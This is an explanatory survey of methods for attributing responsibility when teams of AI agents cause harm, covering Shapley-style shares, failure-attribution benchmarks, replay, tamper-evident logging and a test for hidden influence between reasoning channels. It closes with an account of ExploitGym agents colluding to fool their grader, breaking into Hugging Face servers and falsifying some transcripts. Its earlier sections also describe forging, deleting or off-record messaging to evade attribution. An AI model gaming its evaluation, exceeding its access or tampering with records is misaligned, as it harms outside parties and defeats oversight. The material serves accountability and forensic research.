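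*FunnelAudit* (2026) studies the same problem in product recommendation systems. It compares two scores that average a control's effects over many situations with a search for the fewest changes that would make the control decisive in one recorded incident. One score weights situations as the Shapley value does, and the other, the Banzhaf score, gives every combination of the other controls equal weight. When the question was why an item had appeared, the control with the highest Shapley-type score was nearly always one of those responsible. However, both scores also count effects in hypothetical situations where the recorded outcome had already changed, and those effects can't establish responsibility for the incident.

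The shares also depend on whether the investigator counts devices or programs. Suppose any one of five signals opens the vent, the management program controls four of the devices, and the contractor's program controls the fifth. Dividing by device gives the management program 4/5 and the contractor's 1/5. Dividing by program gives each 1/2, because the vent still opens if either program alone is removed. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value, divides the effect among groups before dividing it within them, so the contractor's device gets 1/2 and the other four get 1/8 each. Calculating it requires knowing which devices belong to each group.

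### What counts as removal

These numbers all depend on how the investigator "removes" a component. Suppose all five signals pass through one network hub. Unplugging the hub keeps the vent shut, but replacing it with another model changes nothing. A hub is essential to the greenhouse, but nothing about this particular hub contributed to the loss.

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of removing or changing an agent in teams of four to six language-model agents: taking it out, asking a language model to imagine its absence, replacing its model, and giving it an improved prompt. They averaged success over many cases of tasks such as planning, office work and programming, so their results concern a team's usual performance, not the cause of one incident.

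Some teams have a central orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. In these teams, removing agents made a few of them look far more important than the rest. Replacing their models gave a more even result because every role was still filled. On the planning task, these teams scored 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement, on a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally.

Imagined removal used the fewest tokens (the units of text that a model processes), about 410,000 compared with 2.17 million for real removal. But on the planning task its predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted that the team would succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 did no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini. An investigator who made the same mistake about a harmful outcome would overestimate the remaining agents' ability to cause it on their own, and so might clear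 an agent whose contribution was decisive.

Lu and colleagues also found that removing one agent at a time ranked agents much as Shapley values did, with about a half to a twelfth of the computation. The exception was an office task where two agents had the same role. There, single removals gave most agents an importance close to zero, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Single removals are therefore a reasonable shortcut for finding a team's bottleneck, but not for investigating suspected redundancy.

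Replacing agents can have the opposite effect from removing them. In a team of medical agents, replacing the models behind three agents raised the team's score on ethics questions by 4 percentage points without reducing its diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. Replacement tests more directly than removal whether a better-behaved agent would have prevented a harm.

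The outcome may also be uncertain if a language model is used to judge whether it occurred. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a judging model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical answers, even with its settings fixed to make it as repeatable as possible. Since the Shapley value combines the scores of many groups, these changes affect the resulting shares of responsibility.

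### Rules for a fair division

Removal can also mean replacing an agent's behaviour with the best it could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so the chance of a crash would still have been 12%.

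Replacing only the first car's decision lowers the chance of a crash from 100% to 20%, an effect of 0.8. Replacing only the second car's decision gives an effect of 0.4, and replacing both gives 0.88. The Shapley values are then

first car: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.4) = 0.64

second car: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to nobody because no choice by the cars could have avoided it. The synergy residual is negative, about −0.36, because each car had a fair chance of preventing the crash alone.

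Mu and Najib prove that this way of dividing responsibility follows three rules:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the avoidable part of the outcome.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an agent that never changes the probability gets nothing.

Shapley originally argued that rules like these allow only one division. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) gives a modern version of the argument. The usual list has one more rule, additivity, which requires each player's share in a combination of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

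Mu and Najib replace additivity with two weaker claims about outcomes, but neither holds in general. One is that an agent's responsibility for a broader outcome is at least as great as for a narrower one, provided the broader outcome was not certain. Suppose the crop dies of frost half the time if the vent is opened, and of mould half the time if it is kept shut. A program that opened the vent has a responsibility of 0.5 for "the crop died of frost", but 0 for "the crop died", because the crop was equally likely to die either way.

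The other claim, that responsibility for "X or Y" is never more than the sum of the responsibilities for X and for Y, is false. Suppose an open vent always kills exactly one crop, either the tomatoes or the cucumbers with equal chances, while a shut vent kills both half the time and neither otherwise. Each crop has a 50% risk whatever the program does, so the program's responsibility for each loss is 0. But opening the vent raises the chance of losing at least one crop from 50% to 100%, so the program's responsibility for that is 0.5. An investigator therefore has to calculate the shares of responsibility separately for each description of the harm.

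Other researchers add rules about incentives. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can be lower for an agent when more of its own actions must change to change the outcome, which would reward the agent for spreading a harmful act over many steps. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes measures that remove this advantage. It also identifies two properties that the modified definition of an actual cause often violates in a simulated card game. Correcting for these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% under one measure and up to 112% under another. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that no method is best overall, because desirable properties conflict.

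### How people divide responsibility

People who have to accept a division of responsibility may not agree with any of these formulas. Saxena, Triantafyllou and Radanović (2026), in *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, ran a large survey asking how responsible players were for the outcome of a modified version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. They compared the answers with several formal measures based on actual causation, and none consistently matched.

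Biases about particular agents influenced people's judgements, as did how much information the agents had when they acted. A removal effect doesn't account for either. Rosa opened the vent after a false warning about humidity. Her removal effect was 1, and it would still have been 1 if she had known about the frost, though most people would judge her very differently in that case.

Psychologists have found that people also consider things a single replay can't capture, such as whether a contribution would have mattered if events had gone slightly differently and how critical it seemed beforehand. People also tend to hold someone more responsible for having influence over others, especially if that person knew they had it. This would count against a program that sends texts to ten workers, even if no single text was decisive.

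A language model is not a dependable substitute for human judges here. In one comparison, people judged members of a team mainly by how hard they tried and how hard they could have tried, while language models judged them mostly by how much they did. By the models' standard, the gateway that stayed silent would get no blame, and a strong worker who made little effort might get less blame than people think is fair.

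## How well attribution methods perform

Language models may divide blame differently from people, but developers already use them to diagnose failures in teams of AI agents. This narrower job involves searching a log that may run to more than a hundred steps to find which agent went wrong, and where. Researchers call it failure attribution, and most published accuracy figures for attribution methods come from it.

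Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. The correct answer for each log is the agent and step of the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. This is a but-for test that corrects the action instead of removing it.

If the greenhouse log includes the management program's order to open the vent, that order is the decisive error, because correcting it keeps the vent shut. But if the log begins with the five devices' signals and any one is enough to open the vent, correcting one leaves four, so no step qualifies. Zhang and colleagues also let the later steps change "to ensure correctness". If that includes correcting the other four signals, the first device to signal is the only one blamed. Both results are wrong, because the five signals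 caused the opening together.

### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 logs. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled by an algorithm and have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from one hand-built team and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. Nobody re-ran the tasks with the errors corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

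Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, as the judge in three formats. In the all-at-once format, it reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step format, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that it predicts contains the mistake, then repeats the choice within that half.

All-at-once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% correct, and step-by-step was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the best judge barely beat chance on steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, which makes naming the agent easier. On the longest logs, all three formats almost never found the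 right step.

The judges' totals were more reliable than their individual answers. On the hand-built team, the judges correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, whichever format was used. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help an investigator explain a single incident.

### Better scores in 2026

Among the 2026 methods, the one in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to score highest on the full set, with 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. It uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step relied on, marks suspicious steps and traces how later agents used their output. In one log, an agent fetched a correct table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step reported the wrong count. The method used the map to trace the error to the second agent, which the experts had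 also identified as the source.

Better models and better methods have both contributed to the improvement since 2025. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested several methods with the same recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and gave them the correct answers to the tasks. A plain all-at-once judge named the right agent in 66% of logs and the right step in 28%. The paper's proposed method, which selects the steps that fed into the final result, scored 70% and 46%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the older GPT-4o and still reached about 69% and 45% over the whole set by tracing how errors spread.

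Small differences between these scores mean little. With 184 logs, a score of 52.7% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Liao and colleagues' lead of 3.45 points on the hand-built team's logs amounts to two logs out of 58.

Attribution is still hard in longer logs. On a benchmark of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, Luo, Ling and Fang found the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases and came within five steps of it in 36%.

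### Inserted errors are easier to find

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't depend on expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. The selection rule makes every inserted error a but-for cause, but it also keeps redundancy out of the benchmark, because it excludes any error that the other agents made up for.

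In two studies, attribution methods scored much higher on Who&When Pro than on other sets of failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the words and word fragments in each step. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 90.9% of Who&When Pro's text logs, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another benchmark. The second set gave the classifier far fewer examples to learn from, but this can't fully explain the gap, because a method that needs no such training also did better on Who&When Pro. That method, from Deng and colleagues, found the step in 80.3% of a sample of Who&When Pro, compared with 52.7% on Who&When. The Pro logs are also shorter, averaging about six records each.

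The inserted errors may also leave recognisable traces. Duan and colleagues' classifier still scored 86.8% after they removed the task descriptions and masked the content words, so it relied little on what each step was about. On types of agent system absent from its training data, it scored 49.0% overall, slightly below the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have scored. Before running its own tests, *BLADE* (2026) had to remove metadata that revealed where the builders had put the errors. Investigators should therefore not expect 90% accuracy on a real incident.

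### Re-running a failed episode

All of these methods analyze a static log, which cannot be rerun. Even the "counterfactual verification" step in Liao and colleagues' method is only a language model's estimate of whether a repair would have worked. If the episode can be replayed, the investigator can make the repair and check whether it works.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes several attribution methods. CausalFlow replaces a suspect step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the failed task then succeeds. Causal Agent Replay (CAR) changes a step, re-runs everything after it and compares how well the task turned out. ErrorProbe works backwards from the visible symptom and tests the suspect steps by running the tools involved.

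The simplest use of such tools is single-step counterfactual scoring, which scores each step by the change that comes from altering that step alone. It doesn't rely on a judge's guess, but it is a single-removal test, so it scores each of the five greenhouse signals 0. CAR can also calculate Shapley values.

Replay requires more than the text of the log. Liu and Li note that hidden state, irreversible actions and outside services that have since changed can all make a replay differ from the original, so someone has to save the random seeds and snapshots of the environment beforehand. *AUDITA* runs its exact replays one at a time because processing several together changes the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding, which can alter a model's output.

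Shapley methods can also be used on static logs if a simulation replaces the replay. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate each agent's Shapley value from a random sample of groups, then multiply it by the improvement they would expect if that agent had worked normally. Their full method found the right step in up to 36.2% of cases. However, the multiplication brings back the weakness of single removals. Each of the five redundant signals has a Shapley value of 1/5, but correcting any one of them improves nothing, so all five score 0.

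### AUDITA's experiments

*AUDITA* first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a signal that arrives after the motor has latched. It then searches for causes, confirms them by replay and checks for broken duties. Its designers compared it with the other kinds of method on two sets of failures.

The first is CulpaBench, a benchmark they built from more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility shared by robots and people. A typical incident is a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Five of its causal structures have 300 random versions each:

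- **Redundancy:** two commands are each enough to cause the incident.
- **Inert twin:** the log is identical, but a locked actuator stopped the second command from having any effect.
- **Preemption:** a halt stops one dangerous command, and a later command causes the incident.
- **Omission:** a supervisor fails to issue a required halt.
- **Delegation chain:** one agent introduces an error and others pass it on.

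The second set contains live failures by language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner sets up the work, three solvers each find an answer, an aggregator combines the answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. The designers inserted faults and confirmed the causes by replay.

In both sets, error is the distance between the responsibility a method assigns to each party and the benchmark's answer.

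| Method | Redundancy | Average of the five structures | Live failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 0.50–0.57 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.589 |
| Single-step scoring | 1.000 | 0.433 | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.452 | 0.223 |
| *AUDITA* without duties | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.408 |
| *AUDITA* | 0 | 0 | 0.159 |

The live score of 0.159 is for a version without access to the correct answers to the problems, and a version with access scored 0.170. On another 579 harmful incidents with randomly combined structures, *AUDITA* again had an error of 0, compared with 0.370 for single-step scoring.

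The designers also created 300 incidents in which an outside event caused the harm and nobody was at fault. *AUDITA* blamed no one. The language-model judges named someone in every run, in all three formats, although the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not issued the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a candidate. These are serious failures for an investigator's tool, but the judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, and the designers did not test a current one.

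### What the errors measure

Most of the differences in the redundancy scores come from duties rather than from how each method handles redundancy. In the redundancy structure, two planners each send a dangerous command, a dispatcher passes it on and a robot carries it out. The accident requires the dispatcher, the robot and at least one planner. Only the planners count as culpable, so the benchmark's answer gives each of them half the blame.

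The published errors match the result of scaling each method's responsibility figures to add up to 1, summing their absolute differences from the benchmark's answer, and halving the total.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Dispatcher | Robot | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Judge that names planner A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Single-step scoring | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
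| Shapley values | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0.833 |
| *AUDITA* without duties | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 |

Single-step scoring fails here because it misses both planners. The Shapley values give the planners equal credit, but their error is high because they also credit the dispatcher and robot, which were necessary to the outcome. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that these two followed the rules. If it covered only the planners, it would give half to each and have an error of 0. *AUDITA*'s causal analysis does worse than the judges, both on this structure and on average, until the duty check removes the dispatcher and robot.

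The live failures hardly test redundancy. In 138 of 145 incidents, a solver that made an error shared responsibility with an aggregator that should have kept the error from affecting the result. Each was a but-for cause, as in the case of a vent that needs both of two signals. Single-step scoring and *AUDITA* without its duty check both had an error of 0.408, so the duty check accounts for the whole improvement to 0.159. A judge that can name only one party has an error of at least 0.5 whenever two share responsibility equally, so its error of 0.589 mostly reflects that restriction.

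The benchmark's answers also follow *AUDITA*'s own definition of responsibility, which is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility restricted to parties that broke a duty. The designers wrote the program that calculates the correct answers separately from the one under test, so an error of 0 is good evidence that the software does what they intended, but not that courts or the public would divide responsibility the same way. This definition matters most when a solver follows every rule but gets the wrong answer. The benchmark counts that solver as blameless, which favours a method that judges only by rules.

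Even with this advantage, *AUDITA* did not always have the lowest error. When the mathematics team ran on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, *AUDITA* had an error of 0.111, compared with 0.041 for Shapley values.

A more independent test is whether acting on a diagnosis helps, because the result doesn't depend on a formula for responsibility. In the simulated facility, one repair guided by *AUDITA* prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as one random repair, though a random repair is a weak baseline. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that teaches agents from past failures, and accuracy on later tasks was 6–15 percentage points higher than with the same system without the diagnoses.

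### Static logs and large incidents

*AUDITA*'s advantage disappears when it cannot replay the incident. On Who&When, it had to run in a reduced version that only reads the log. This version named the right agent in 41% of cases and the right step in 32%, while the three judge formats, using the same language model, scored 41–51% for the agent and 26–34% for the step. A grower who wants the benefits of replay therefore has to prepare for it before an incident.

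*AUDITA* is also limited by the number of candidate commands. Its search is exhaustive, so each additional candidate roughly doubles the time. A query takes 0.92 seconds with eight candidates and 62 seconds with 14. The error stayed at 0 throughout, but at this rate 20 candidates would take about an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. The search can easily handle the five greenhouse signals, but not the 100 valves on the water main unless the investigator can use the fact that the valves are interchangeable. *AUDITA* also excludes harm that builds up gradually rather than occurring at a definite moment.

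### Tests with an adversary

In most of these tests, no one is trying to avoid detection. The failures in Who&When are ordinary mistakes, Who&When Pro inserts its failures one at a time, and CulpaBench draws its main structures at random.

Only *AUDITA* includes tests with an adversary. In some, insiders arranged for an innocent party's routine conduct to become decisive, as with Rosa's report. In others, attackers forged or deleted records, or coordinated partly off the record. The designers also flooded the log with harmless commands from an innocent party to see whether the volume would attract blame. The volume made no difference to *AUDITA* or to any of the methods they compared it with.

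None of these tests covers attribution laundering. CulpaBench includes redundancy, but its designers set the amount, and no attacker adjusts it in response to the investigation. The designers took redundancy from legal and philosophical theory because they found no example in 42 public records of robot accidents. Whenever several things went wrong in those accidents, the harm required all of them. But those records describe accidents, so they don't show how often redundancy would appear if a system were trying to avoid attribution.

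## False, missing and unrecorded evidence

Every replay starts from a record and inherits its errors, so some of *AUDITA*'s adversarial tests used forged and deleted records. The grower has so far trusted a log that lists five "open" signals shortly after 2 a.m. If the management program keeps that log, her evidence comes from the main suspect. Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD to address this problem, which they summarise as "the record is produced by the suspects".

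A false record can distort a removal test in either direction. One example is the arrangement where any one signal opens the vent. If only the timer signalled and somebody adds four false entries, a replay of the log gives the timer a removal effect of 0, when the true figure is 1. If all five devices signalled and somebody deletes the other four entries, the replay gives the timer an effect of 1, when the true figure is 0. So forgery can create the appearance of redundancy, and deletion can make one of several interchangeable devices look like the only cause. A more accurate replay doesn't correct either error, because it still relies on the false log.

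### How a sealed record works

The first protection is a digital signature. Each device holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to compute a signature from the text of each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid new one without the private key. If the timer signs its signals, the management program can't forge one without the timer's key.

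Signatures don't stop somebody from rearranging or removing old entries, so sealed logs also use hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Changing a single character of the text changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 41. Whoever controls the log could recompute every later hash, so the log's keeper regularly sends the latest hash to outsiders, such as the grower's insurer. A rewritten log would then no longer match the hash the insurer holds.

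*AUDITA* seals a whole period of messages at once. It hashes the messages, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, remains. Checking one message among 1,000 against the root takes about ten other hashes. The manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can all hold the same root, so none of them can change the record without the others being able to detect it. The records are small, at 393 bytes per signed message and 118 kilobytes for a complete incident.

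Proving that nobody altered the surviving entries doesn't prove that none are missing. Sardianos and colleagues therefore number the entries in each channel. If the gateway's entries jump from 16 to 18, the investigator knows that entry 17 is missing, even though its contents are gone. In *AUDITA*, messages cite earlier messages by their hashes and recipients return signed receipts, so a deleted message leaves traces in other parties' records.

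However, a message that never entered the log leaves no gap in the numbering. This happens if the program phones Rosa over a line that nobody records. Before each seal, someone who controls the live recorder can also drop a message that no outsider yet knows about. Sealing more often and keeping several recorders reduce this risk.

A seal doesn't make an entry true either. The program's text to Rosa about dangerous humidity could have a valid signature, an unbroken chain and the right number, and still be false. The seal would prove that the program sent the text, which is useful evidence against the program, but it wouldn't show whether the humidity was dangerous.

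### Recording outside the agents' reach

HANSARD moves the recording out of the agents' hands. It places independent recorders, called witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass through in order to act:

- when it calls a language model;
- when it uses a tool, such as the vent's motor;
- when it sends a message to another agent;
- when it writes something to memory;
- when it delegates a task.

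The witnesses keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor, and they don't follow instructions in the material they record. If they did, an instruction inserted into a weather bulletin could make a witness skip the next entry. The record also includes any reasons an agent gives for its actions, but the investigator is not allowed to treat those reasons as evidence of what caused the actions. This restriction seems wise because Mythos 5 often said that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

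If one organisation runs all the witnesses, it can still corrupt them together. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat such a recorder from inside that organisation, and aim only to make it contradict records held elsewhere. Suppose the gateway's manufacturer has a record of delivering message 17, but the grower's log doesn't include it. At least one record is wrong, and an investigator knows where to look. In HANSARD, each organisation would publish its roots continuously and disclose the contents only under legal process. Roots are small enough to keep for years, while the EU's AI Act only requires some logs to be kept for six months. But a root can only authenticate a copy of the contents that somebody kept. If no copy survives, the root proves little more than that a record existed.

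The design then limits what investigators may conclude from each grade of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | a story that fits an ordinary log | a hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | a sealed log from one witness, with checks for changes and gaps | what the record contains, and what to repair |
| E2 | E1 plus replays, with the margin of error and the extent of the search | what caused the harm |
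| E3 | E2 plus independent witnesses in different organisations | which principal to name |

The highest tier available depends on preparations made before the incident. Without sealed recording, nothing can rise above E0. E2 also requires saved seeds, model versions and tool responses for a replay. E3 requires standing agreements between organisations. A grower who starts investigating at dawn with an ordinary log would therefore stay at E0, no matter how hard she worked.

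These tiers are rules that Sardianos and colleagues chose, and because HANSARD is still only a design, nobody has measured how often a finding at each tier is wrong. The researchers don't know whether recording at all five points is practical in a busy system, or how to establish that a replay is valid. They recommend withholding E2 when a company may have silently updated the model behind its service. An operator has to know about every unwitnessed channel before claiming that a record is complete.

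### Forgery, deletion and messages off the record

*AUDITA* reports how a working system handled attacks on its record in simulated incidents. The tests ran the same forgeries against the sealed record and against a copy with the same text but no signatures or seals. The forgeries did not change the verdict on the sealed record, where the error stayed at 0. On the unsealed copy, they raised the error to as much as 0.365 and framed an innocent party in all 450 tests.

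The zero is partly a result of the design, because the causal analysis excludes entries that fail verification. The designers call this result a check of the mechanism. The damage to the unsealed copy is more informative, because it suggests how easily someone could mislead an investigator who has only an ordinary log.

Nobody can prevent deletion in the same way, so the system calculates each party's degree of responsibility under every version of events that fits the surviving evidence, and reports the lowest and highest results. Suppose the timer and gateway both signalled, either signal was enough, and somebody later deleted the gateway's entry. The timer's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the gateway's signal reached the vent and 1 if the timer acted alone, so the system reports a range of 1/2 to 1. With five redundant devices and one missing entry, the range for each of the other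 four would be only 1/5 to 1/4.

Across 450 deletion tests, the range always contained the true value and the error never exceeded 0.122. The system also flagged every deletion and named the author of the missing message. These results matter most when a guilty party deletes its own messages. *AUDITA* proves that such a deletion can lower the bottom of that party's range but cannot bring the top below the level that the full record established, so the party cannot fully clear itself this way.

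Messages outside the recorded channel are harder to deal with. When the designers moved 31% of the coordination off the record, the system could no longer detect 0.157 of the responsibility. It did not assign anyone too much responsibility in any of 1,200 simulated draws. They conclude that an auditor who is missing such messages loses coverage but doesn't accuse people wrongly.

That conclusion may not hold for every arrangement. Suppose again that the timer and gateway both signalled, but that the gateway's signal never passed through the recorded channel. An auditor with no sign of it would give the timer a degree of responsibility of 1, twice the correct figure. A deletion leaves a gap, so the auditor knows to widen the range, but here there is no gap. The designers also knew that exactly 31% of the coordination was missing because they had removed it themselves. An investigator of a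 real incident usually has no such figure and can clear someone only on the recorded evidence.

### Testing for influence between private channels

Sometimes the unrecorded channel is inside the AI system. Some systems divide a model's work into roles, each with private notes and public statements. A proposer might work out an answer in its notes and then announce it. A verifier might then check the announcement without access to those notes. If the notes influence the verifier anyway, its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

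Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tested for this with a kind of replacement. The test starts with a recorded exchange and swaps the proposer's private notes for notes from a different exchange. The public statement and the verifier's recorded response stay exactly the same. The model then calculates how probable that response is with each set of notes:

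Δ = average surprise with the swapped notes − average surprise with the original notes

Surprise here means each token's negative log probability. A positive Δ means the response was more probable with the proposer's real notes, even though the verifier was not supposed to have them. If Δ is 0.05, each token becomes about 5% less likely after the swap, and a 100-token response becomes roughly 150 times less likely.

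Lorup compared this with simpler tests on two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. The verifier could read the private notes in one version, while a mask blocked access to them in the other.

| Test | Signs of influence without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| phrases shared with the notes, excluding those in the problem and public statements | 64% | 54% |
| repeating nonsense planted in the notes | 0% | 0% |
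| swapping the notes | 54.4% | 13.6% |

The shared phrases were misleading because two roles that solve the same problem write the same equations. The planted nonsense was misleading in the opposite way because the model could read it but had no reason to repeat it. Only the swap clearly separated the two versions.

The first swaps were also flawed, because the replacement notes could differ in length from the originals. This kind of model encodes each token's position, so a change in length shifts everything after the notes and can change the probabilities without any leak. Lorup therefore used replacement notes with the same number of tokens. In 13,734 comparisons across three further versions of the masked model, Δ exceeded 0.05 in 23.6–39.3% of swaps of the proposer's notes, but in only 2.3–7.0% of swaps in the opposite direction. The two directions are not perfectly comparable, because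 most of the opposite swaps needed an artificial continuation of the conversation.

The influence passed through the proposer's public statement, although the statement's wording never changed. The model had read the private notes before computing its internal representation of the statement, and the verifier's role used that representation as well as the words. When Lorup blocked the route from the notes to the representation, Δ was exactly 0 in all 13,734 comparisons. Cutting the only remaining route guarantees a zero, so this is a check on which route carried the influence, not a second measurement of its size.

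A complete transcript of the conversation would not have contained this channel. But the channel requires both roles to share one model's internal computation, and separate agents that exchange only text have to build their own representation of each message. The test can also miss information that a proposer hides in its choice of public words, which matters for secret sharing. Those words are the same before and after the swap, so Δ can be zero. Lorup's results come from closely related versions of one model, and the method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also measures influence, which may be harmless or even intended.

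### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 investigators had to reconstruct an attack by hundreds of agents from records those agents had been trying to manipulate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted route, and some of these began looking for ways to cheat.

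METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an exchange of messages and files among AI agents. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation for six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared software repository. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

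Most of the agents wanted to fool the program that they believed would score their work. Some thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have information about that program. On July 11, after one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

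Some agents had more influence than others. One arrived about ten hours after the first message, received a file of notes from the board's founder, and began assigning work to others. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from near 20% to about 5% as other coordinators took over. Its assignments also spread beyond its own messages, because recipients passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

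### What the record could establish

METR's understanding of the intrusion depended heavily on which records it had. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators realised only then that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the main coordinator's name. The first search had targeted suspicious actions, so it missed much of the organising, which often consisted of ordinary-looking requests.

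METR used the larger set to check how complete its evidence was. It picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to an agent, leaving one unexplained. By this measure, the record was good enough to establish who said what to whom. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing because system resets had erased some of it and some transcripts ended early.

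The names on the board were weaker evidence because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages, and METR counted 19 public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR's tracing avoids this weakness because it relies on each agent's recorded actions, not the name in the message.

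Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small-scale cases. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages on the board, but can't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the repository before OpenAI copied the messages. Some communication also took place elsewhere. OpenAI chose which data to share and could redact the report, although the investigators say OpenAI was forthcoming.

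Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying deliberately, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

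### Why the main causal questions stayed open

Knowing that a coordinator sent 10% of the assignments isn't enough to determine what would have happened without it. Many agents were working on the same projects before it arrived, and it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents might have given out the same work in its absence.

Even the founder of the message board may not have been a but-for cause. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, and activity might have moved there if the founder's board hadn't existed. Hundreds of agents were working on the attack when one of them first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Without that agent, another might have succeeded an hour later, or none might have.

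Something close to a joint removal happened by accident early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. But so many ordinary participants also stopped that the drop doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered, and the attack had already failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

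Replays could have helped with these questions. An investigator might restart agents just before they joined the attack, delete the coordinator's messages, and count how many still joined. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it also prevented researchers from testing why the attack happened. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, they could still run such tests later in an isolated environment.

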